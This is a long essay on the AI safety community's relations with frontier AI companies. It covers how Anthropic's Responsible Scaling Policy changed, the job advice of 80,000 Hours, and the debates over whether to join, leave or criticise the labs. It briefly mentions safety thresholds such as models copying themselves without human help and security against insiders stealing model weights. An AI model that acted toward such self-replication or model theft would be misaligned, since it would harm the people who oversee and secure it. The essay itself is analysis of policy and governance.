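The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company announced that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most common tests, and wrote about pushing the boundaries of what AI could do. A critic on LessWrong thought this was misleading, because either the announcement was wrong about Opus or Anthropic had released a model better than its rivals', which supporters had believed it wouldn't do.

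Others thought the release was consistent with staying slightly behind. GPT-4 was a year old by then, and Opus did much better than it only on a test of graduate-level science questions. Opus also did worse than one of OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-4. On this view, Anthropic had caught up and had exaggerated in its marketing. That defence stopped applying fairly soon, because Anthropic's later releases have regularly advanced the frontier.

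Some defenders said that Anthropic had already made its position clear in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. Under the policy, the company could build models as capable as it liked, provided that its safety measures kept up. The critic had read the policy too, but believed that Anthropic had promised to stay at or behind the frontier and took the policy to be an extra restriction on top of that promise. Gwern decided that he should have read the policy more carefully.

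### The commitment to pause

The RSP was at least in writing. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratories' biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Existing models were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level had its own requirements for security and safe release. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If the tests showed that a model was approaching a level for which the company was unprepared, Anthropic would stop training.

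The central commitment in Anthropic (2023) was to "pause the scaling" of the company's models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic would also manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it "acceptable" for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. Anthropic did foresee loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That autumn, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

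The same document allowed the board to amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, as long as the company published the change first. Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the promise to plan financially for a pause, and Samin points out that the list of changes omitted this. The company had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below it, but it acknowledged only in March 2025 that it had abandoned that promise. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users getting past a model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

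Even after these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

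An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Neither case covers a close race with a careless competitor, which Anthropic itself considers likely and in which its supporters would most have wanted a promise.

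In its new policy, Anthropic argues that a careful company might be right to keep going, because if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Scott Alexander used much the same reasoning in 2015 to argue that OpenAI shouldn't give its discoveries away.

Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong with the old policy. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. But the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety,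 and Anthropic thought that the strictest security standards might be impossible for one company to meet without state help.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by quietly defining the higher levels to be easy to satisfy. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and under the original policy rivals' recklessness was no excuse. Supporters valued the commitment because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who no longer wanted the company to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would later want to be free.

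Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it was free to do so before it had any policy.

An Anthropic employee had written down, before he joined or as each issue arose, what would make him resign. His list included a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. Somebody asked him on LessWrong whether version 3.0 of the policy counted as one. Anthropic had followed its procedure for making changes, but the questioner couldn't see how the policy could serve as a red line if the company could rewrite it when it became too burdensome. The same problem applies to anyone who supported Anthropic because of the RSP,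 since they were relying on its leaders' future judgement more than the word "commitment" suggested.

### Two critiques from 2025

Besides the broken expectations, Ellen objects that Amodei and his colleagues had been accelerating AI ever since they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thinks the safety community should not have helped them start a second company that would compete on capabilities. He sympathised with them at the time and now thinks he was wrong to. He grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but still considers it reckless. He also acknowledges that his case is limited by its focus on eight people, especially Amodei, when Sutskever officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's language models.

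One commenter replied that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the people who worry least will build it. The commenter thought this mattered far more than the small delay a boycott might achieve. Whether this is right depends on whether worried employees make their company behave differently, and on how long the delay would be. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

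Ellen and Samin both doubt that Anthropic's governance could restrain the company. Ellen complains that the people the trust chose for the board, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, were known for making companies grow. The employee with the list of red lines replied that the trust has the formal power it was meant to have, and that it was reasonable to take time to find the right people. Another commenter agreed about the formal power but thought Anthropic's leaders had a great deal of influence over the appointments in practice.

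Samin mainly argues that Anthropic's leaders have shifted toward favoring lighter regulation. In 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits of AI models. The following year Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before any disaster occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the best practices were, and that the law should instead punish companies for actual catastrophes. By Samin's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, but the company never formally supported the bill. By 2025 Amodei was arguing that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.

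Samin argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some of their changes should have made the company more cautious, and he sees almost none that did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one large piece of news, such as the race that followed ChatGPT, can honestly push many opinions the same way. The unannounced changes support his case better, because people who have honestly changed their minds have less reason to hide it.

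### Amodei's answer

By 2026 Anthropic no longer presented itself as a company that stayed behind. It announced a model called Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public as too dangerous, mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Holding back its best model resembles the policy that Gwern remembered, but the stated reason was the model's danger, not the risk of provoking competitors.

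The company also remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, included this in a list of complaints in October 2026, along with the new RSP and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden many state laws on AI. In a long published reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark and the bill better, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. He said the company had always aimed to start a "race to the top", in which its example would raise standards throughout the industry, and that this works far better from the frontier. He called the advantage of being at the frontier a lesson he had "learned repeatedly", which suggests that he wasn't so sure of it at the beginning.

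The best-known success of this strategy doesn't fit the lesson very well. OpenAI adopted a framework similar to the RSP in December 2023, when Anthropic's best model was still Claude 2, which was substantially weaker than GPT-4. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, after the release of Claude 3. The British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in the autumn of 2023, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

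Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year. It had supported SB 53, a California transparency law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thought that in several cases other considerations had compelled the company to act. He finds Anthropic frustrating and considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, Anthropic's approach could work if AI safety mainly requires competence and care, but if the problems go much deeper, the outlook is grim for everyone.

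### Did the supporters defer?

Tallinn did not defer on the decision to invest. He knew the main objection, discussed it with two of the people most likely to press it, and went ahead for reasons he can explain. Moskovitz may have deferred to Karnofsky, but the public evidence is one sentence in a footnote by Ellen. Moskovitz also talked to Amodei directly, and nobody has said what he would have done without Karnofsky's advice.

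People who believed that Anthropic would stay off the frontier were trusting Amodei about his intentions rather than his view of AI strategy. They could have evaluated his view of strategy by reading the arguments, but that wouldn't have revealed what he intended to do. To check his intentions, they could have asked him to put them in writing or compared what he had told different people. They could also have read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, where the stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, with no mention of staying behind other developers.

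Deference is more likely among those who backed the company because people they respected had done so. One critic in the Claude 3 discussion assumed that much of Anthropic's support was "trust/deferral based", and suspected that the company had left its intentions vague because engineers who cared about safety preferred an employer that wasn't racing. Some engineers probably joined because they thought Anthropic wasn't racing. But the work was interesting and many wanted to study frontier models, so they might have joined anyway. No engineer has said publicly that they would have refused the job if they had known the company's intentions.

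The employee with the list of red lines has stayed. He joined in 2021, considers many of Ellen's factual claims wrong, and says he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he thought they were right. He says his views rest partly on "a lot of non-public information". He may well have judged the matter for himself, but outsiders who accept his conclusion must take it on trust.

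## What has 80,000 Hours advised about jobs at frontier AI companies?

Many people turn to 80,000 Hours when they are offered a job at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general AI models, and know nobody there whose judgement they trust. 80,000 Hours publishes a long review of whether to take such jobs, gives free individual advice, and runs a job board that includes vacancies at these companies. It has always been hesitant in the review. That hesitation is harder to convey on a job board, which either lists a vacancy or doesn't, and much of the argument since 2023 has been about what readers infer from a listing.

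### The first review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published *Should you work at a leading AI company?* with the recommendation "it's complicated". When 80,000 Hours cross-posted the article to LessWrong, it expanded the question in the title to include non-safety roles, which were more contentious.

80,000 Hours based its case for those roles on career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that let a person do more good later. It thought this was probably the job's biggest effect for anyone early in a career, because junior staff have little direct impact. It also thought that speeding up AI was "probably harmful" overall, since society would have less time to prepare. It reconciled these views by arguing that many jobs in capabilities work (work that makes AI systems more powerful), especially junior ones, would do no harm.

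One junior engineer can reasonably believe that about herself, but it is a weaker basis for advising thousands of readers, whose combined effect could be large even if each one's is tiny.

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to capabilities work, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety", but wasn't sure that any of them was balancing success and caution properly, and it declined to recommend one over another. It advised readers to form their own views, and to talk to other people before accepting a job.

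### What readers thought a listing meant

Readers of the job board could easily skip all this. At the top, 80,000 Hours told them that the jobs were "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". But staff used a weaker standard, listing a job if the right person could do important work in it or learn something useful there, and they sometimes disagreed with the employer's mission.

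In 2023, an effective altruist who had mistaken the 80,000 Hours job board for a list of high-impact jobs ran a Twitter poll about it, explaining that some listings were there to build career capital and that readers couldn't tell which. Of the 140 votes, 55 per cent were for "didn't know, and it's important". This is weak evidence about the board's users as a whole, because the voters were whichever effective altruists happened to see the poll, and its wording encouraged them to be annoyed. But the voters probably knew 80,000 Hours better than the many users who find the board through a search engine, so the misunderstanding may have been more common among users than among voters.

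Staff replied that they couldn't sort the jobs into two groups because every job offers some of both, but they rewrote their published explanations and planned to mark the organisations they most recommended. The poll's creator considered the problem mostly solved by September 2023, but added an update in August 2026: "Looking at the job board, I think it's misleading again."

Suppose a software engineer sees a job on the board, clicks through to the company's own page and applies. She is deferring to 80,000 Hours if she trusts it without having seen its reasons for listing the job. If she thinks the job will reduce the risk from AI, but staff listed it because it would teach her to manage large computing systems, she is deferring to a judgement they didn't make.

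Remmelt Ellen, who later wrote the critique of Anthropic's founders, complained privately about such listings in May 2023. They included an IT support job at OpenAI and a job at Anthropic as a "prompt engineer and librarian". 80,000 Hours removed one job he had flagged. In February 2024 he complained publicly that similar jobs were still listed.

Benjamin Hilton, who had written the review, answered that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. Ellen had asked whether anyone knew how many applicants read the review before applying. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, said each AI company's entry was supposed to link to the review, but the links had accidentally disappeared a few weeks earlier. He restored them and took down the prompt engineering job.

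### The case for removing OpenAI

In spring 2024 several senior safety researchers left OpenAI. The company had promised their team 20 per cent of its computing power and reportedly hadn't delivered it. It also emerged that OpenAI had been using departing employees' equity to make them sign secret agreements not to criticise it. In July, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He published his appeal without consulting 80,000 Hours first, because in his experience private talks about this sort of thing are "more paralyzing than helpful".

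Arnold thought an individual might do good at OpenAI with a clear plan, a firm grasp of which research matters and enough independence to resist the company's culture. But he thought such people were rare and that a public job board was a poor way to find them. He also objected to helping a company recruit for free when it had misled the people trying to make it safer. He argued that OpenAI now had to show that it deserved good staff. Promises would no longer persuade him, but he would reconsider if Altman left. He would also have preferred 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought that case was less clear.

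Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an existential catastrophe. But he didn't think listing a job meant endorsing the employer. Since the news broke, he had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that even if OpenAI were completely reckless, the world would be better off if nobody could steal its models.

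Arnold admitted that he had no decisive answer on security jobs, but he pressed harder on safety jobs. OpenAI was advertising for an alignment researcher, and he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the job was really capabilities work labelled as safety. He asked how Barnes would know. Barnes said that he left out some OpenAI jobs for this reason. For the rest, he relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be "straightforward lies". He would change his mind if a team went about a year without publishing relevant safety research, or if OpenAI rewrote the team's goals to put less weight on safety.

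Arnold had the stronger argument. OpenAI had just broken a written promise about this kind of work, and a company may sincerely call work alignment when it mostly improves its products, so a description can mislead without being a lie. Barnes's first test would also take a year to fail, and people would accept jobs in the meantime. An applicant who trusted the job board was partly trusting OpenAI's account of itself, passed on by a source she found more credible.

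Another commenter asked what the listing achieved, as opposed to the job, arguing that anyone likely to do valuable safety work at OpenAI has already heard of the company. The listing would therefore mostly influence undecided people, by lending OpenAI some of 80,000 Hours' reputation. These people would be deferring in the full sense, since they might not have applied without the listing. But the commenter may have underrated how useful a job board ordinarily is, since a security engineer can know that OpenAI exists without knowing that it has a suitable vacancy.

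People proposed two main remedies. One was a blunter warning. Arnold drafted one telling applicants to judge for themselves whether each role did more good than harm, and Barnes conceded that the existing note was out of date and changed it. The other was to split the job board into a list of employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a wider list of jobs that might still be worthwhile, perhaps on a separate website under another name.

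Habryka at first objected that splitting the job board into separate sections would treat readers as unsophisticated. When the proposal's supporter replied that many people would only glance at the page, he agreed and said he liked the idea. But he still wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend whatever jobs it judged best and to be willing to criticise the employers harshly. He compared it to a credit-rating agency, which is no use if it can't publish a bad rating. The supporter largely accepted the comparison, but thought that some public courtesy prevents needless fights. Each drafted a warning, and they disagreed mainly about how bad to say OpenAI was.

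### The current review

80,000 Hours was already revising the review when Arnold wrote. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced the new text that August, explaining that events over the previous year had made the organisation "more concerned about working for frontier AI companies". The new text, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023), was still current in September 2026, with small updates.

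The recommendation is still "it's complicated", but it is now more cautious. It describes "some" roles as promising, rather than "many". The risk of helping to build dangerous AI moved to the top of the list of drawbacks, as one reader had requested in July. In the list of advantages, high pay and prestige have replaced the chance to shape a company's approach to safety. 80,000 Hours now thinks that the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. The jobs to avoid include sales, fundraising, communications, human resources and operations, as well as research on more powerful models.

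80,000 Hours still thinks that safety research can be among the most valuable work available. Researchers inside a company get better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues. But 80,000 Hours admits that this research can also do harm, because an AI that does what people want is more useful and so attracts investment. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Christiano and Habryka had argued about. It guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but says that people disagree sharply about which research does.

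The case for security jobs is the most robust, because protecting a model from theft is probably worthwhile even at an irresponsible company. The case for policy jobs is more mixed. Staff can design a company's safety rules and contribute to laws, but this means helping the company write the rules for itself and its competitors. 80,000 Hours credits the companies with helping to bring about a US executive order on AI.

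80,000 Hours considers "don't do capabilities work" a reasonable rule of thumb with exceptions. Slower research might lead to the compute overhang that Altman warned about, or someone might think one company is so much more careful than the others that helping it win is worth some acceleration. The organisation also believed that work done after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning, mattered less for long-term progress. That advice now looks wrong, because companies soon began to get very large gains from reinforcement learning at that stage.

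The review also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway, which Christiano and Tallinn both used in some form. If a company offers you the job, it probably expects you to do it better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, you would probably do more harm. High salaries also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate means more work gets done. However, 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who thought that one more researcher could hardly matter in a field where about 6,000 authors attended a single conference. The adviser added that this doesn't hold for "big actors", which arguably include 80,000 Hours because it influences many careers.

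80,000 Hours warns that the pay can make these jobs hard to leave and that colleagues can change a person's mind without giving good reasons. It has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for safety jobs. It tells readers not to rely on what employees say about their company, because companies attract people who believe in them. It also recommends an article by Karnofsky on how AI companies can reduce risk, and discloses his ties to Anthropic and to 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

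The review is now dated. The specific worries it lists are about OpenAI, and it still cites Anthropic's RSP as an example of a company setting a good standard, although Anthropic dropped the policy's central commitment in February 2026.

### The board since July 2026

In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. He thought AI that transforms the world could quite plausibly arrive within five years and wanted experienced people to work on that. The board still covers AI, biosecurity, nuclear security, research on large strategic questions and building effective altruism. He announced no new rule for AI companies, and the review still links to a list of their vacancies.

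Junior jobs in the three demoted fields remain on the board because they teach habits that would be useful in AI work later. The charities advertising them presumably want people who care about malaria or the welfare of hens. The manager acknowledged that he values the jobs differently from the charities and promised to make this clearer on the board. 80,000 Hours once used the same career-capital argument to justify listing an IT support job at OpenAI, and applicants could misread the charity listings in the same way.

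He also reported that over roughly the previous year, 88 per cent of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, and 8 per cent only or mostly on other jobs. This suggests that most users already wanted to work on AI before they came to the job board. The board may still influence which employer they choose, but nobody has published figures on that.

### Joining, leaving or refusing

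People who accept that AI could be catastrophic have moved from arguing about job boards to arguing about whether anyone who believes this should work at frontier AI companies at all.

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated its main beliefs about AI. The team aimed, among other things, to let readers who didn't trust the staff check their reasoning. When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and values Claude should have, he tried to do the same for his own decision. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) set out the case against the move so fully that one reader called it a complete justification for not going.

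Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, try. He joined Anthropic because he thought the work was important and that he was unusually suited to it, and because he wanted to see up close the AI development he had been writing about from a distance.

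In reply to the objections, he says he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because companies at the frontier can do things others can't, such as showing regulators credible evidence of danger. But he says his decision doesn't depend on this, since a person can do good inside a harmful institution. To people who would rather work on stopping AI development, he replies that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, and would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. He expects his colleagues and shares in the company to influence his views somewhat.

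Carlsmith mostly concedes two objections. The first is that Anthropic already employs a great deal of the community's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company. He calls this a real concern and says that he is "biting the bullet". The second is that his move will make some people trust Anthropic more. He accepts this, and offers the essay so that they can see exactly how much he endorses. That helps readers who get through it, but many more people will hear only that a respected sceptic took the job. The reader who had called the essay a justification for not going also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had said that he wouldn't explain publicly how he compared his alternatives, so readers can't check the most important part of the decision.

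Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind modern AI, gave the opposite advice in October 2026. His open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), was addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He said he had once played down the danger because he needed to believe his life's work was harmless, and he asked company staff to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to take part in work that might be bringing humanity close to disaster. He granted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship.

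Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Critics doubt that LawZero can keep up with the companies' spending. If it can't, people who move there might give up influence over the systems that actually get built. Karnofsky similarly argues that if Anthropic as a whole dropped out, several competitors that don't want to slow down would be delighted and would find it easier to hire.

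A LessWrong post took a third position in September 2026, around the time that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. It urged employees to stay, openly refuse to do harmful work, and make the company decide whether to fire them. The post argued that these companies attract talented people by seeming thoughtful and sincere, so firing a respected employee for following her conscience would shock her colleagues and attract more press attention than a resignation. It also argued that somebody who quits is likely to be replaced by somebody with fewer scruples.

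Many readers voted for the post, but many commenters attacked it. Several predicted that the company would give the objector a harmless job with no influence, then wait for a mistake that made firing her look reasonable. Others found it hard to say which tasks are harmful. One pointed out that everyone understands a resignation, while staying on and refusing some of the work is easy to fake and rationalise. Another reply was that former employees have founded useful organisations, and that Coxon's resignation had made the national press and prompted Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, to say publicly that he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Coxon had arranged the coverage beforehand, so a spontaneous resignation might get much less. A former OpenAI recruit said he had refused harmful work, including capabilities work, from his first day, but thought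 his experience was unusual because he had an easygoing manager and an established reputation.

Carlsmith and Bengio agree about most of the facts, and both think the danger is grave and that no company is ready. They disagree about how much one more careful person inside a company can achieve, and about whether the alternatives outside the companies are good enough.

### Do safety-minded staff change what companies do?

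80,000 Hours thinks that complaining internally, whistleblowing or resigning will in many cases make no difference, or may backfire, and that a wish to influence the company "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. Carlsmith is similarly wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business.

OpenAI's history mostly supports them. Its safety researchers reportedly couldn't get the computing power they had been promised, and OpenAI dissolved their team after the team's leaders left. The company did stop demanding silence from departing staff, but only after a public outcry. Employees did force OpenAI to reverse Altman's dismissal, but nearly all of them had threatened to leave. Safety-minded staff are too small a minority to make that threat.

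The largest test so far came in July 2026, when employees of several companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI. According to figures reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day or so, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The staff totals are approximate figures from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share could mean that it hires more worried people, that it makes signing feel safer, or both. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, which is less than asking for a slowdown.

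The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) linked subsequent pauses in training partly to it. If that is right, it is the best evidence yet that employees can slow a company down. But the companies were also under other pressure. Earlier in the year, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and American officials had made OpenAI delay part of a release.

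Staff have shown more clearly that they can influence the public. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, and that heads of AI companies called for a slowdown within days. But in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) still thought competition pushes all these companies to spend too little on safety.

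This evidence counts against joining a company mainly to push it to act responsibly. It doesn't settle whether a particular researcher should take a job there, because a good safety technique is valuable even if her employer ignores her opinions on everything else. The public record may understate what insiders achieve, since an employee who talks a company out of a dangerous release usually can't tell anyone about it, but most of the arguments that insiders lose also stay confidential.

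## Why did AI safety organisations say so little against the AI companies?

Research institutes, charities and funders working on AI safety outside the AI companies were freer to criticise them publicly than employees were, yet for years they rarely criticised OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Critics often attribute this to deference. The people who kept quiet have given a wider range of reasons, most of which have little to do with trust in a leader's judgement.

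### How quiet were they?

AI safety organisations said very little against the AI companies before ChatGPT. In *What just happened?*, Ngo lists only four notable discussions of whether the community should challenge the companies: Hoffman's post, another by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, Alexander's original objection to OpenAI, and a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT. All four are by individuals, not by funders or leading safety organisations.

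Some people did object in private, as Christiano apparently did when OpenAI was scaling up its models. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how people in the field for years talked mostly "behind closed doors", among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Outsiders didn't hear objections made in private, so they couldn't use them to decide whether to trust a company.

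ChatGPT changed this quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was far too little and that the whole world should stop indefinitely. A new group, PauseAI, began protesting outside companies' offices. MIRI, which had been a research institute for two decades, announced in January 2024 that it would put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public. That year Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that graded the companies on their safety practices.

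These were exceptions. The best-known statement of 2023 was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it because it blamed nobody. Moskovitz was one of the few funders to complain about a particular company, in his since-removed post about Anthropic. The claim that safety organisations were silent is close to true for the years before ChatGPT. After its release, they said a great deal about the danger of AI but much less about the conduct of the companies building it.

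### Fear of alienating the companies

While working on his history, Ngo looked up Shimi's post and found that he had strongly downvoted it. A strong vote on LessWrong counts as several ordinary votes, so it can push a post out of sight. Ngo thinks he did it because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and he was horrified by how sycophantic he had been.

Ngo's account is unusually good evidence, because people seldom volunteer something so unflattering and the vote is on record. His motive is less certain, since he was reconstructing it years later. Votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so Shimi could have seen only that some readers disliked his post, and might have concluded that they found it unconvincing. Ngo was worried about what would happen if OpenAI noticed the post, and nothing in his account suggests that he was deferring to someone else's view that it was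 wrong.

The worry was reasonable. Lawfare pointed out that the board's safety-focused members lost their positions after the failed attempt to remove Altman. But it is hard to find much that the safety community gained from OpenAI by being polite. Influence that depends on never criticising a company is also weaker than it looks, because the company has little to fear from ignoring it.

In *Asks for Anthropic*, Stein-Perlman tried to separate his project of helping the companies improve from his "crusade" to hold them accountable. He addressed his list of requests to Anthropic because he thought it was the best of the companies on safety and the most likely to listen. He would have asked any other company for most of the same things "plus lots more". A reader who ranked the companies on safety by counting public complaints could therefore get the order wrong. Within three days, Stein-Perlman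 decided that publishing the list had been a poor use of people's attention, though he still thought the requests were fine.

### Money and friendship

Lewars says organisations already ask what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans. They could easily ask the same question before attacking Anthropic, where several of the funder's former staff now work. But there is little public evidence that this silenced anyone. Ngo blames people's wish to stay inside "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security" without naming a critic who lost a grant.

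Jan Kulveit, who leads a small research group called ACS, described a subtler effect in the comments on Ngo's essay. At a retreat in early 2023, the group realised that language models were held back by having nowhere to write out their reasoning, and that software built around a model could make it more useful. Both ideas later became important ways of making AI more capable. The group published neither and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if it had pursued the ideas, it would probably have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Funders don't reward people for holding back, though none punished the group for it.

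Kulveit thought the same was true of critics. Kokotajlo is widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about the company. Kulveit argued that a wiser Kokotajlo might have refused to join, but that few people would then have noticed him.

Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but he wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted a few million dollars. Kulveit answered that people rarely face the choice in those terms. He said their beliefs shift gradually until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people just produce better justifications. If he is right, people find it hard to separate self-interest from sincere belief even in themselves, and a researcher could pass every test for independent agreement, with reasons of his own that he had checked himself, and still hold the opinion because of who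 pays him.

The influence of friendship is harder to trace, because people don't usually write down what they decided not to say. The ties are close. Carlsmith showed his essay about moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it. He disclosed this, and the essay is still franker about Anthropic's failings than most outsiders were. Friends of a company's staff often know more about it and can criticise it more precisely. But they may also be gentler with the people responsible, and readers can't tell how much they have left out.

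### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Rationalists encourage one another to assume that an opponent is mistaken rather than malicious. *What just happened?* treats this norm as one of the main causes of the silence. Ngo argues that Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, benefited from it for many years while pursuing a great deal of power. Members found it much easier to say that a company's argument was wrong than to say that its chief executive didn't believe it, so the community never openly established who was reasoning in bad faith.

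Altman was an especially difficult case. Ngo says that his voice and manner seem so sincere that people who meet him explain away the discrepancies. When someone finally catches him in a lie, they stop trusting him, but they struggle to convey this to others because the lie may have been about something small. Sutskever and Brockman put their own doubts about Altman in a 2017 message that the public didn't see for years. Expecting outsiders to assume good faith until they have proof works badly when that kind of evidence is available only to insiders.

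Much can still be said for the norm. One reader of Samin's 2025 critique agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" that somebody should collect in one place, but thought Samin had set out to lower people's trust in Anthropic rather than work out what was going on at the company. Working that out would have meant asking, for each broken expectation, whether Anthropic's leaders had deceived people or changed their minds. Critics who skip this question make mistakes that make their criticism easier to dismiss. Ngo himself had to withdraw an accusation against Amodei.

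### Contracts and company rules

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, in which they promised never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

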